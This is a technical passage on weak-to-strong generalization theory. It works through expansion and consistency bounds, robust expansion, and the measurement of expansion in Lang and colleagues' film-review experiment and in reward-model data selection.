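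The proposition omits an exception for when these reviews are few enough to fall below the floor q. Suppose there are 240 of them, 30 per cent of G, and q is 0.3. The condition then doesn't cover this set and may hold for the rest of the model class. But the copy is inconsistent at the other 560 reviews in G, which make up 56 per cent of Sᵢ. The theorem allows at most 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 50 per cent, so it doesn't apply to the copy.

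The bag-of-words classifier can copy the two-word rule, so the proposition applies to it. This student lacked only consistency under the earlier definition, but under Definition 4 the expansion condition usually fails too.

A large neural network can also fit almost any labels, but the theorem may still apply to it because F need only contain the students that training can produce, and these may not include a copy of the teacher. Lang and colleagues point to earlier distillation experiments in which students with enough capacity to match their teachers did not match them exactly, possibly because optimisation is difficult. A penalty on large weights could exclude copies too. For ridge regression, a simpler setting, Moniri and Hassani prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation.

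A richer model class therefore has two opposing effects on the bound. It may let the student fit the pseudolabels more closely, which lowers the weak error, but it may also include students that reproduce more of the teacher's mistakes, which lowers c. In the running example, a richer class that reduced the weak error from 0.22 to 0.18 and c from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise the bound from 0.13 to about 0.16. Lang and colleagues note that this agrees with benchmark results, in which the better choice between a richer and a more restricted student varies by task.

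### Comparison with the earlier theorem

In Appendix C.2, Lang and colleagues compare Theorem B.1 with Wei and colleagues' Theorem A.2, the version that requires expansion only around the teacher's mistakes. To do so, they restate the older theorem in terms of relative expansion. Let d be the factor from M to G, so that any set of mistakes above the floor q, as a share of M, reaches at least d times that share of G. The restated theorem requires d > α/(1 − α) and

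P( f(x) ≠ ỹ(x), or f is not consistent at x | Sᵢ ) ≤ α + q · (d(1 − α) − α).

It then gives

err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≤ 2(qα + Rᵢ(f)) + err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) − α.

The threshold α/(1 − α) means that every such group of mistakes must have correctly labelled neighbours whose total probability is greater than the group's own. When α = 0.2, d must exceed 0.25. The only threshold in Theorem B.1 is c > 0, so it can apply where the older theorem doesn't. Lang and colleagues found that it did for one of the two classes in their film-review data, but it didn't prove correction, because the bound for that class was above the teacher's error.

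Inconsistency also adds less to the new bound than to the older one when the teacher is fairly accurate. Its coefficient is 2α/(1 − 2α) in Theorem 4.1 and 2 in the older theorem, so the new coefficient is smaller whenever α is below one third. At α = 0.2, each percentage point of inconsistency adds about 0.67 percentage points to the bound instead of 2.

Lang and colleagues also consider it an advantage that c appears in their bound. In the older theorem, expansion appears only in the conditions. Theorem 4.3 reintroduces it through the training objective, so one has to know c before training. The practical gain is probably small, since a rough value of c is enough for that objective.

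Their remaining argument concerns the original co-training setting with independent views, where the teacher sees one view and the student the other. Count two inputs as neighbours if they have the same student view. Every student is then perfectly consistent, because it gives the same label to inputs that look identical to it. Independence makes both c and d equal to 1, with q = 0. Theorem B.1 becomes

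err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≤ ( err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) − α ) / (1 − 2α),

which is the bound that Blum and Mitchell proved for this setting. With α = 0.2 and a weak error of 0.22, it gives 0.033. With q = 0, the restated older theorem covers only students with a weak error of at most α, and α is the lowest weak error possible here. Lang and colleagues conclude that it covers only students that reach the exact optimum, which training on a finite sample cannot guarantee.

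But this conclusion depends on keeping q at zero. If all sets expand, then all sets above any minimum size expand too, so we can choose a larger q. With q = 1/30, the older theorem allows a weak error of up to 0.2 + 0.6/30 = 0.22. Its bound is 2 × 0.2/30 + 0.22 − 0.2 = 0.033, the same as Theorem B.1's. In the co-training setting, choosing q to suit the student in this way always gives Blum and Mitchell's formula, so the new theorem has no advantage there.

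The older theorem can give a tighter bound than Theorem B.1. The earlier class of 100 points has 40 isolated points and ten mistakes with five correctly labelled neighbours each. For a perfectly consistent student with ten disagreements, the older theorem gives a bound of zero. Theorem B.1 allows q to be at most 0.8 for this student. The 40 isolated points and the 35 neighbours of seven mistakes make up 83 per cent of G, which is more than q, but they reach only 70 per cent of M. The factor c is therefore 0.84, and the bound is about 0.035. Both theorems apply here, so one can compute both bounds and use the lower.

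## Replacing worst-case consistency with average consistency

In the bounds so far, a student is consistent at an input only if it gives every neighbour of that input the same label. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way rarely achieve this, because for almost any photograph, some change too small to see makes the classifier choose another class. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

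If every input had such a neighbour, the consistency loss would be 1. The bound in Lemma 4.2 of Wei and colleagues would then be above 1, so any classifier would satisfy it. Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues would not apply, because it requires the student to be consistent on some inputs.

Yet students often outperform their teachers without adversarial training (training on the worst neighbours that a search can find). Lang and colleagues cite the language models of Burns and colleagues as an example. They also cite a 2023 study by Li, Zhang, Schmidt and Ratner, *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-Supervised Learning for Weak Supervision*, as evidence that adversarial training does little to improve either pseudolabel correction or coverage expansion.

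More recent theory also studies ordinary training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses gradient descent when a two-layer network learns from the labels of a linear one, but only for data with a particular structure. However, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary training often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the data distribution shifts.

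### Agreeing with most neighbours

Lang and colleagues therefore relax the definition of consistency. Let

r(f, x) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x) )

be the probability that the student gives a random neighbour of x a different label from x. The student is η-consistent at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. With η = 0, this is the old definition. A positive η allows a few exceptions at each input.

The share of inputs at which a student fails this test is easy to bound. Suppose that, for a random input from some region A and a random neighbour of it, the student's labels differ with probability at most γ. Lemma B.1 states that

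P( f is not η-consistent at x | A ) ≤ γ/η.

Suppose the student's prediction on an input differs from its predictions on 2 per cent of the neighbours, on average (γ = 0.02), and the student fails the test when the figure for an input is above 20 per cent (η = 0.2). By Markov's inequality, the student fails on at most 10 per cent of inputs, because a larger share would push the average above 2 per cent. The true share may be much lower. It would be 2 per cent if all the disagreement came from inputs where the student's prediction differed from its predictions on every neighbour.

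Estimating γ requires only pairs of neighbours, not correct labels. Training methods that compare an input with a random augmentation also reduce a quantity closer to γ than to the worst-case loss. The match isn't exact, because r(f, x) draws neighbours in proportion to their probability in the population, whereas a paraphrase model, for example, may produce a common phrasing too rarely and an odd one too often.

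### The example graph

A student that may disagree with a few neighbours could disagree with exactly the ones that the proof relies on. To limit the damage, Lang and colleagues measure how much of the data each link accounts for. Their example graph has one node for each possible input and a link between every pair of neighbours, with weight

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′).

The weight between two inputs that are not neighbours is zero, and w(V, U) is the total weight between the sets V and U. For a given input x, the weight of each link is proportional to the neighbour's probability, so r(f, x) is the share of x's total weight that lies on links to neighbours the student labels differently from x.

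Suppose there are 12 correctly labelled negative reviews and ten mislabelled ones, all equally likely, and let U be a set of six correctly labelled reviews. Each review in U has five mislabelled neighbours: four shared by all of U and one that no other review in U has. U has 30 links of equal weight, 24 to the shared neighbours and six to the others. U contains half of the correctly labelled reviews, and its ordinary neighbourhood contains all ten mislabelled ones, so the ratio of the second fraction to the first is 2.

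Now suppose the student labels U and the four shared neighbours correctly but mislabels the other six neighbours. Each review in U gets a different label from one in five of its neighbours, so the student is η-consistent there with η = 0.2. Yet it has corrected only four of the teacher's ten mistakes. The six links that join differently labelled reviews carry a fifth of the weight but lead to 60 per cent of the neighbourhood.

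The *robust neighbourhood size* of U in a region A discounts such links. Definition 6 sets it to

P₁₋η(U, A) = min{ P(V | A) : w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U) }.

The robust size is the smallest share of A that a set V can take up while keeping at least a share 1 − η of U's link weight. In the example, with η = 0.2, the four shared neighbours keep 24 of the 30 links, so the robust size is 40 per cent and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.8.

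Robust expansion is the earlier relative expansion with this size in place of the ordinary one. A collection of subsets of B satisfies (c, q, η)-robust expansion on (A, B) if every set U in it with P(U | B) > q has

P₁₋η(U, A) > c · P(U | B).

The definition can be pessimistic because it pools the link weight of the whole set, whereas the student's consistency is tested at each input separately. With η = 0.1, V has to keep 27 of the 30 links, which takes the four shared neighbours and three others, so the robust size is 70 per cent. But at this η, an η-consistent student cannot disagree with even one neighbour in five, so it would correct all ten mistakes.

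### How the earlier proofs carry over

Call a link good if the student gives both ends the same label, and bad otherwise. Let Ñ(U) be the inputs that at least one good link connects to U. Lemma B.2 states that if the student is η-consistent at every input in U, then

w(Ñ(U), U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U).

Bad links account for at most a share η of the weight at each input in U, so summing over U shows that they account for at most a share η of the total. The rest of the weight is on good links, which all end in Ñ(U).

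Ñ(U) is therefore one of the sets V over which Definition 6 takes the minimum, and it must be at least as large as that minimum. If U is large enough to expand, this gives

P(Ñ(U) | A) ≥ P₁₋η(U, A) > c · P(U | B).

The old proofs used only the neighbours in N(U) that have the same label as some member of U, and Ñ(U) is the set of those neighbours. For covered inputs, U is the same set as before, except that the student need only be η-consistent there, and the student corrects all the teacher's mistakes in Ñ(U). Lang and colleagues also bound the student's error on uncovered inputs, and there U contains the uncovered inputs that the student gets wrong and at which it is η-consistent. The student gives the same wrong label to their correctly pseudolabelled neighbours in Ñ(U), and these mistakes count towards the weak error.

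Lang and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 4.3, which is unrelated to Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3. Both of Lang and colleagues' bounds keep the same form when robust expansion replaces expansion and η-consistency replaces consistency. The same change works for the older theorem that starts from the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) reuses these definitions to explain correction through "overlap" inputs, which contain both a pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can learn.

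### What the lost inputs cost

With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.2, the proof may have to exclude up to 10 per cent of inputs. On covered inputs, this raises the error bound less than in the older theorem. In the running example, with a weak error of 0.22 and an expansion factor of 0.8, a perfectly consistent student has a true error of at most 0.13. If the *robust* expansion factor is also 0.8, inconsistency on 10 per cent of inputs raises this bound to 0.18, which is still below the teacher's error of 0.20. In the older theorem, where the coefficient is 2, the same inconsistency would add 0.20 to the bound.

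### Links that lead outside the region

Robust expansion is harder to satisfy than these figures suggest. As worded in the preprint by Lang and colleagues, Definition 6 lets V be any set of inputs but counts only the part of V inside A towards V's size. If at most a share η of U's link weight leads into A, V can be everything outside A. This V keeps enough of the weight but contains nothing in A, so the robust neighbourhood size is zero. No positive expansion factor is then possible, so no guarantee follows.

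Suppose an uncovered review has ten equally likely neighbours, only one of which is covered. With η = 0.1, a student can be η-consistent on that review and still give the covered neighbour a different label. Nothing then connects the student's label for the review to any pseudolabel. The zero therefore reflects a real limit on what η-consistency can guarantee.

Graph theorists had defined robust expansion somewhat differently. Kwok, Lau and Lee (2015), in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality and Analysis of Local Graph Partitioning using Vertex Expansion*, look for the smallest set outside S that receives at least half of the link weight leaving S, so the set and the weight both concern the region outside S. One could change Definition 6 in the same way, by counting only the weight that enters A, but Lemma B.2 would no longer be enough. The lemma limits bad links as a share of all links, and all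 the bad links it permits might lead into A. The proof works if one also measures consistency separately, as the share of an input's neighbours *in A* that get a different label.

With the definition as it stands, the example with η = α = 0.2 is optimistic. The bound for covered inputs requires more than 20 per cent of the link weight to enter the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher covers half of a class and mislabels a fifth of that half, its mistakes make up 10 per cent of the class and would receive 10 per cent of the weight if links were spread evenly over the class. The bound would then require η below 0.1. At γ = 0.02, Lemma B.1 could no longer rule out losing 20 per cent of inputs. Even with a robust expansion factor of 0.8, that would raise the bound in the running example to 0.23, above the teacher's error.

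One of Lang and colleagues' bounds for uncovered inputs, Theorem B.3, needs only links to correctly labelled inputs. With evenly spread links, those would receive 40 per cent of the weight in this example, so η = 0.2 is allowed. If c is the robust expansion factor from uncovered inputs to correctly labelled ones, the bound is the share of inputs lost plus the larger of q and

err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) / (c(1 − α)).

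### Choosing η

With a larger η, fewer inputs are lost, but V can drop more links, so the robust expansion factor falls or stays the same. The table shows both effects in Theorem B.3 for a teacher with an error of 0.10, a student with a weak error of 0.12, and γ = 0.01. It assumes that 60 per cent of the link weight of every uncovered set leads to correctly labelled inputs, spread evenly over those it reaches, that the ordinary expansion factor is 1, and that q is small enough not to matter. Dropping a share η of the weight then removes a share η/0.6 of the inputs reached, which leaves a robust expansion factor of 1 − η/0.6.

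| η | Inputs lost, at most | Robust expansion factor | Bound on the error on uncovered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 per cent | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 10 per cent | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 5 per cent | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 per cent | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 2 per cent | 0.17 | 0.82 |

At η = 0.6, the factor reaches zero and the bound disappears. For a student with γ = 0.001, the best η is around 0.06, which gives a bound of about 0.16.

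Training doesn't involve η, so one can compute the bound for several values of η afterwards and keep the lowest bound, as long as the robust expansion factor is known for each value. Very small values of η may not improve the bound. For example, if every input has ten equally likely neighbours, any η below 0.1 requires agreement with all ten, which is the worst-case condition. Lowering η further would not change the number of lost inputs, but it would increase the γ/η estimate of that number.

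## Measuring expansion on real data

Applying the bounds requires a value for the relative expansion factor, which the earlier examples assumed. For a set U in region B, one can estimate U's share of B by sampling from B and counting the inputs in U. The share of region A made up of U's neighbours is harder to estimate, because one has to know whether each sampled input from A has a neighbour in U.

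A sample rarely contains any of those neighbours, even when the population expands well, so searching the sample for them would usually give an estimated expansion factor of zero.

There are also too many sets to check. A hundred reviews have about 10³⁰ subsets, and the expansion factor depends on the worst one. Lang and colleagues cite a 1981 proof that checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete. Once someone finds a badly expanding subset, it can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always quickly rule out that one exists. Their theorems require expansion only for the sets that students can generate, and Lang and colleagues leave open whether those sets can be checked efficiently.

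### An oracle that produces neighbours

Lang and colleagues avoid searching for neighbours by generating them. They assume access to an oracle n, a procedure that takes any input x from A and returns a neighbour n(x) in B. If n(x) falls in U, then x has a neighbour in U. Therefore

P(N(U) | A) ≥ P( n(x) ∈ U | x ∈ A ),

and the estimated factor for U is

ĉ(U) = (share of the sample from A with n(x) in U) / (share of the sample from B in U).

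Suppose a student is right on 720 of 800 correctly labelled reviews, so U is 90 per cent of G. The oracle rewrites each of the 200 mislabelled reviews as a correctly labelled one, and 144 of the rewrites, or 72 per cent, fall in U. The estimate is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. If another 20 mislabelled reviews have a neighbour in U that the oracle didn't produce, then 82 per cent of M has a neighbour in U and the true ratio is 0.91.

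The oracle therefore never overestimates a set's neighbourhood, whichever of the available neighbours it picks, as long as each n(x) is a neighbour of x and lies in B. A rewrite that turns a negative review into a positive one is no longer in B, and counting it can make the estimate too high.

### Sampling error and Theorem 5.1

When you compare many sets, some will by chance seem to expand more in the sample than they really do. Theorem 5.1 bounds this error for all the sets at once. The bound depends on the VC dimension, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset.

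Let D be the VC dimension, q̄ the smallest share of B that any set in the family takes up, and n_A and n_B the sample sizes. Let c(U) be the population value of the ratio that ĉ(U) estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set in the family satisfies

ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ (4/q̄) · ( 1/√n_A + 4/√(n_B q̄) ) · √( D log(2e(n_A + n_B)/D) + log(8/δ) ).

(The printed theorem omits a factor that appears in its proof, and this version restores it.) The required sample grows roughly in proportion to D and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. It grows faster as the sets get smaller, and halving q̄ roughly quadruples the sample needed from A and multiplies the sample needed from B by eight.

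Lang and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the family of students' mistake sets has a VC dimension no higher than that of the students' model class. The proof doesn't cover the sets used in their error bounds, which include only the part of each mistake set where the student is also consistent.

The theorem's constants are large. The SentenceBERT embeddings in the experiment have 768 numbers each, so a linear classifier on them has a VC dimension of 769. Even if every set took up nearly all of B, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 500 million reviews from each region. The theorem shows that finite data can reveal expansion in principle, but it provides almost no guarantee for samples of a realistic size.

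### Searching over retrained students

Finding the set with the lowest ĉ(U) is still intractable, and the answer would not be useful with a small sample. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can produce almost any labelling of 1,000 points. One of these classifiers would probably be right on every sampled review in G and wrong on every rewrite from the oracle, which would make the estimated factor zero. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce that classifier.

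Lang and colleagues therefore consider only students that their training procedure can produce. They retrain the student on several random subsets of the training data, compute ĉ(U) for each resulting student on separate data, and keep the lowest value.

This search can miss the set with the lowest expansion, so it tends to overstate expansion. After five students have been retrained, a sixth retrained the same way has a one in six chance of giving a lower value than all five, ignoring ties. It would take 59 retrainings to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 5 per cent of students with the lowest expansion.

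The oracle lowers the estimate and the limited search raises it, while sampling error can do either. The procedure gives no way to tell which effect is larger, so the measured factor is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one, and is evidence of expansion but not proof.

The search is unnecessary for a single student that is already trained, because the proofs use only that student's own sets. But the procedure needs correct labels to sort the sample by class and to identify the teacher's mistakes. Anyone with those labels could measure the student's error directly, so Lang and colleagues use the procedure to test their assumptions, not to train or select students.

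### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues applied the procedure to the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher is the two-word rule, which covers 6 per cent of reviews. If a review contains both words, the rule labels it by the more frequent one and abstains on a tie.

The student is a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. In each of five runs, it trained on a random 80 per cent of the covered training reviews, and its accuracy on the pseudolabels of the other 20 per cent determined when training stopped. Lang and colleagues note that many studies use correct labels at this step, which raises accuracy considerably.

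The neighbours are paraphrases from a pretrained model. Lang and colleagues rewrote covered reviews as uncovered ones by blocking the model from generating either of the two words. To rewrite a mislabelled review as a correctly labelled one, they started with a paraphrase containing neither word, picked a sentence at random and had GPT-4 reword it to include the word that matches the correct class. They repeated each step until the result met the requirements.

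The second kind of rewrite is a paraphrase of a paraphrase. Counting it as a neighbour enlarges the neighbourhood over which the student has to be consistent.

A classifier trained on correct labels checked that each rewrite kept the sentiment of the original review. A linear classifier trained on correct labels with the same embeddings has an error of 10.6 per cent on the reviews, so the check may have missed some rewrites that changed the sentiment.

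### Results on covered reviews

The table gives the lowest expansion factor and the highest errors that Lang and colleagues report from the five runs.

| Class | Teacher's error | Expansion factor from G to M | Student's weak error | Bound on true error | Observed true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

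If we ignore consistency, the factor is the student's accuracy on the rewritten mislabelled reviews divided by its accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. For example, accuracies of 82 and 97 per cent would give a factor of about 0.85.

With the tabulated values and no inconsistency, Theorem B.1 gives 0.050 for negative reviews and 0.374 for positive ones, which agrees with the reported bounds. The bound proves correction only if the expansion factor is above about 0.58 for negative reviews and 0.56 for positive ones. The measured factor is well above this threshold for negative reviews and somewhat below it for positive ones.

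The observed errors fit this pattern, and Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it doesn't. The contrast is less clear in the averages over the runs. On covered positive reviews, the students' mean accuracy was 69.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, slightly above the teacher's 67.1 per cent, although the worst student was not more accurate than the teacher.

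The figures for negative reviews are slightly inconsistent. The mean accuracy was 95.5 per cent, so the mean error was 4.5 per cent. If both sets of figures describe the same five runs, the worst run cannot have had an error of only 4 per cent. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.4 points, its error must have been at least 5 per cent, which leaves no gap between the bound and the observed error.

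The samples are also small. At these coverage and error rates, the test split contains roughly 100 mislabelled negative reviews and 160 mislabelled positive ones. If the estimates come from that split, the numerator of each ratio has a standard error of about four percentage points from sampling alone.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the opposite direction, from the teacher's mistakes to its correct labels, which the older theorem of Wei and colleagues requires. The factor was 0.32 for positive reviews, below the threshold of 0.49, so the older theorem doesn't apply to them. For negative reviews it was 0.17, above the threshold of 0.12. The theorem bounds a perfectly consistent student's error on these reviews at about 0.06, so it also proves that such a student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes.

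### Results on uncovered reviews

For uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues use a bound with two expansion factors. The factor c₁ measures how much sets of the student's mistakes expand into the correctly labelled covered reviews, and c₂ measures how much sets of its correct predictions expand into the mislabelled covered reviews. A consistent student mislabels the correctly labelled neighbours of its mistakes and corrects the mislabelled neighbours of its correct predictions. Both add to its weak error, so the weak error limits how many mistakes it can make.

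| Class | c₁ | c₂ | Bound on true error | Observed true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are below 0.5, the error of random guessing. The students did well given how little of the data the rule covers. Their mean accuracy on the whole test set was 81.8 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels.

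For a perfectly consistent student, and with a negligible minimum set size q, the bound is

( err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) − c₂α ) / ( c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α ).

The tabulated values give 0.353 for negative reviews and 0.338 for positive ones. Rounding can explain why the first differs from the reported 0.37, because the calculation divides 0.012 by 0.035. Inputs that round to the same two decimals could give anything from 0.05 to 0.62. A small measurement error in any input would have a similar effect, so 0.37 is not very informative.

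The low c₁ for negative reviews may partly reflect the oracle, which produces only one rewrite for each covered review and so probably misses many links to the student's mistakes. On average, the students were wrong on about 14 per cent of uncovered negative reviews. If a student with that error rate were wrong on only 2.2 per cent of the rewrites, the ratio would be 0.16.

Measuring c₂ makes these bounds useful. Theorem B.3, which uses only c₁, gives error bounds of 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both worse than random guessing.

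### The missing consistency measurement

Lang and colleagues say in their appendix that they ignored the share of inconsistent inputs when computing the bounds, and they report no measurement of it. All four bounds therefore assume a perfectly consistent student. This assumption matters much more in some regions than in others.

On covered negative reviews, each percentage point of inconsistency adds only about 0.23 points to the bound. The bound would reach the teacher's error only if the student were inconsistent on about 26 per cent of these reviews, so the evidence for correction is fairly robust to this omission.

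On uncovered negative reviews, each percentage point of inconsistency adds about 4.1 points to the bound. Lang and colleagues' theorem for uncovered inputs simplifies this coefficient, but c₁ and c₂ differ so much here that the simplified version is negative, so the figure of 4.1 comes from an earlier step of the proof. The theorem also requires the student's weak error plus its inconsistent share to be below c₁(1 − q − α), which is at most 0.142 for these reviews. The weak error is 0.12, so the student could be inconsistent on at most 2.2 per cent of them. On uncovered positive reviews, the limit is about 21 per cent, and each percentage point of inconsistency adds about 1.6 points to the bound.

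A student with no consistency training would have to be consistent across every paraphrase of nearly 98 per cent of reviews, which is demanding. Average consistency would be easier to achieve and to estimate, but the bounds that use it need robust expansion. The oracle gives only one neighbour per review, which shows that a link exists but doesn't measure how much of the link weight would remain if a few neighbours were removed. The measurements therefore support ordinary expansion between the regions better than they support the numerical bounds.

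### Generated photographs

Wei and colleagues looked for expansion in images generated by BigGAN, a neural network that turns random vectors into realistic pictures and can supply unlimited samples. They took generated images that a classifier got wrong and searched the generator's whole output for similar images that the classifier got right.

They show typical pairs of misclassified images and the correctly classified neighbours that the search found, alongside the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 generated images, which are much further away. This difference is direct evidence for the distinction between population and sample that the theory relies on.

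The pairs are weaker evidence for expansion itself, because many misclassified images could share the same few neighbours. A search can also find an image that the generator produces very rarely, which adds almost nothing to a neighbourhood's probability.

A generated distribution may also expand more readily than real photographs. BigGAN maps random vectors to images continuously, much like the smooth map in Wei and colleagues' proof for curved classes. Gradually changing the vector gives a chain of images between any two generated images of the same class. Real photographs of a class may fall into separate groups with nothing in between, and a test on generated images could not detect such gaps.

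### Neighbourhoods in reward-model training

Expansion has also influenced how researchers choose training data for language models. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of only its final answer. Their main task is to predict how suppressing one gene affects the activity of another in a given type of cell.

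They generated 351,000 chains of reasoning with more than 4.2 million steps, far too many for experts to check, so language models labelled the steps instead. One model judged each step under three prompts, while others continued the reasoning from that step several times to see how often they reached the correct answer. A majority vote determined the pseudolabel.

Chan and colleagues then sorted the steps by two kinds of agreement. Self-consensus is high when the labellers agree about a step. Neighbourhood consensus is high when they also tend to agree about each of the 20 steps with the most similar embeddings. One version of the method counts only neighbours that concern biologically similar genes.

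A reward model trained on 100,000 chains, selected for a balanced mix of these types, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 64.5 per cent on a type of cell it had not seen in training. Training on all 351,000 chains gave 64.0 per cent. Chan and colleagues also trained reward models on only some types of steps. The table gives their average F1 scores on the unseen type of cell.

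| Steps used in training | F1 score, per cent |
|---|---|
| High self-consensus and high neighbourhood consensus | 63.40 |
| The same, plus steps with high self-consensus only | 64.16 |
| The same, plus steps with high neighbourhood consensus only | 64.66 |
| The same, plus steps with neither | 64.23 |

Chan and colleagues regard the third row's advantage over the second as consistent with expansion. But the difference is only half a percentage point, and adding steps with neither kind of agreement helped about as much as adding steps with high self-consensus. On a separate task about genetic variants and disease, adding steps with neither kind of agreement gave better results than adding steps with high neighbourhood consensus alone, for both reported embeddings (90.1 against 87.7 per cent, and 90.2 against 89.1). The experiments support training on a selection of the data, but they don't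 show that neighbourhood structure accounts for the gains.

Neighbourhood consensus measures whether labellers agree about similar steps, whereas expansion concerns how many mislabelled steps have correctly labelled neighbours. If all the labellers share a misconception about a pathway, steps about that pathway can have high consensus but wrong pseudolabels.

Chan and colleagues prove an error bound of the same form as Theorem B.1, but they assume expansion and do not estimate the expansion factor. Their version replaces the division into correct and incorrect pseudolabels with a probability that each pseudolabel is correct. The proof applies expansion only to neighbours to which the student gives the same label, although their definition of expansion counts all neighbours. That step is justified if the student is perfectly consistent at the inputs in question, but not in general if it is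 only η-consistent there.

Estimating the expansion factor for reasoning steps with Lang and colleagues' procedure would require correct labels for a sample of steps and an oracle that could rewrite a mislabelled step as a similar one with a correct pseudolabel. Such rewriting is easy with the two-word rule, because inserting one word determines the pseudolabel. But if the teacher were a panel of language models, one would have to generate candidate rewrites and run the whole panel on each.

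## Recognising when the guarantee does not apply

A user can check for several failures of the assumptions before training a student, and for the rest soon afterwards. The table lists them in roughly the order a user could check them.

| Failure | Visible sign | Term of the bound | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher mislabels half or more of a class | The class nearly disappears from the student's predictions | Teacher's error α | Needed |
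| Neighbourhoods cross classes | Inconsistency stays high despite training | Separation μ or consistency loss R(f) | Needed |
| A group of mistakes has no correctly labelled neighbours | Often none | Expansion factor c | Needed |
| A group of uncovered inputs has no covered neighbours | The teacher abstains on all their neighbours | Expansion factor from uncovered to covered inputs, or minimum set size q | Not needed |
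| The student is inconsistent | Its labels differ between neighbours | Consistency loss R(f) | Not needed |
| The student copies the teacher | Its weak error on new covered inputs is too low | Expansion factor c | Only for the teacher's error rate |

### Checking the teacher and the neighbourhood

Suppose the teacher mislabels 60 of the 100 inputs in a well-connected class, giving them all the same wrong label. A perfectly consistent student must give all 100 inputs the same label. The correct label differs from 60 of the pseudolabels and the wrong one from 40, so a student that minimises weak error chooses the wrong one. Its error in that class is 100 per cent, compared with the teacher's 60. Good expansion does harm here because it spreads the majority label whether or not that label is right.

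The class would disappear from the student's predictions, which is visible without correct labels. A class can also shrink because the student has removed inputs that the teacher wrongly assigned to it. A small labelled sample can distinguish these cases. With 50 labelled inputs from the class and an observed teacher error of 30 per cent, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a true error of 50 per cent is unlikely. But if the class makes up only 5 per cent of the data, finding those 50 inputs by random sampling takes about 1,000 labels.

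Neighbourhoods that cross classes are harder to spot. Suppose that for 5 per cent of reviews, a paraphrase model produces at least one rewrite with the opposite sentiment. A student that labels every review and rewrite correctly is then inconsistent on those 5 per cent. Further consistency training can reduce this figure only by making the student mislabel a review or its rewrite.

A high consistency loss can come from poor training as well as from a poorly chosen neighbourhood. To find out which, a person can label some of the neighbouring pairs on which the student's predictions differ. If the correct labels often differ too, the problem is the neighbourhood. Labelling some random neighbouring pairs also helps, because a student that has learned to ignore a class boundary will predict the same label on both sides of it.

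A group of mistakes with no correctly labelled neighbours may produce no warning sign. In the running example, the rule labels 800 negative reviews correctly and mislabels 200. Suppose 60 of the 200 come from the fan forum and resemble only each other. A perfectly consistent student could correct the other 140 and copy these 60. Its true error would be 6 per cent, compared with the rule's 20 per cent, but it would be wrong about all 60 forum reviews. The relative expansion factor is at most 0.7, because no set of correctly labelled reviews can reach more than 140 of the 200 mistakes.

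*Trust Functions* (2026), summarising recent theory, attributes part of the gap between weakly supervised students and students trained on correct labels to systematic mistakes of this kind. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the data distribution shifts. Dropping the labels the teacher is unsure about would therefore not necessarily remove a group of such mistakes.

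Uncovered inputs are easier to check. One can generate, say, 20 paraphrases of each uncovered review, without forcing any word into them, and see whether the rule labels any. Finding none is not conclusive, because if the rule covers 5 per cent of a review's paraphrases, there is still a 36 per cent chance that all 20 are uncovered.

If 10 per cent of the uncovered negative reviews really have no covered neighbours, a student can mislabel that entire 10 per cent without contradicting any pseudolabel. When the model class includes such a student, the minimum set size q has to be at least 0.1, and the error bound can't be lower than 0.1. The student might still do well on these reviews, for instance if chains of other uncovered reviews connect them to covered ones, but the bounds count only direct neighbours.

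### A minimum weak error

Once a student exists, its weak error provides another check. Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues limits the true error on the covered inputs of a class. Since no error can be negative, the limit can't be negative either. Its denominator is positive, so its numerator must be at least zero, which gives

err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) ≥ α(2c′ − 1) − 2c′α · Rᵢ(f), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

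With α = 0.2 and c = 0.8, c′ is 0.833. Under the assumptions, a perfectly consistent student disagrees with at least 0.2 × 0.667, or about 13 per cent, of the pseudolabels in this class. If it disagrees with fewer, at least one of the assumptions is false.

One can raise this minimum by using more than the fact that errors aren't negative. A student that disagrees with 13 per cent of the pseudolabels can correct at most 13 of the teacher's 20 percentage points of error, so its true error is at least 7 per cent. In general,

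err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≥ α − err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ).

Combining this with Theorem B.1 for a perfectly consistent student gives a simpler and higher minimum:

err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) ≥ cα.

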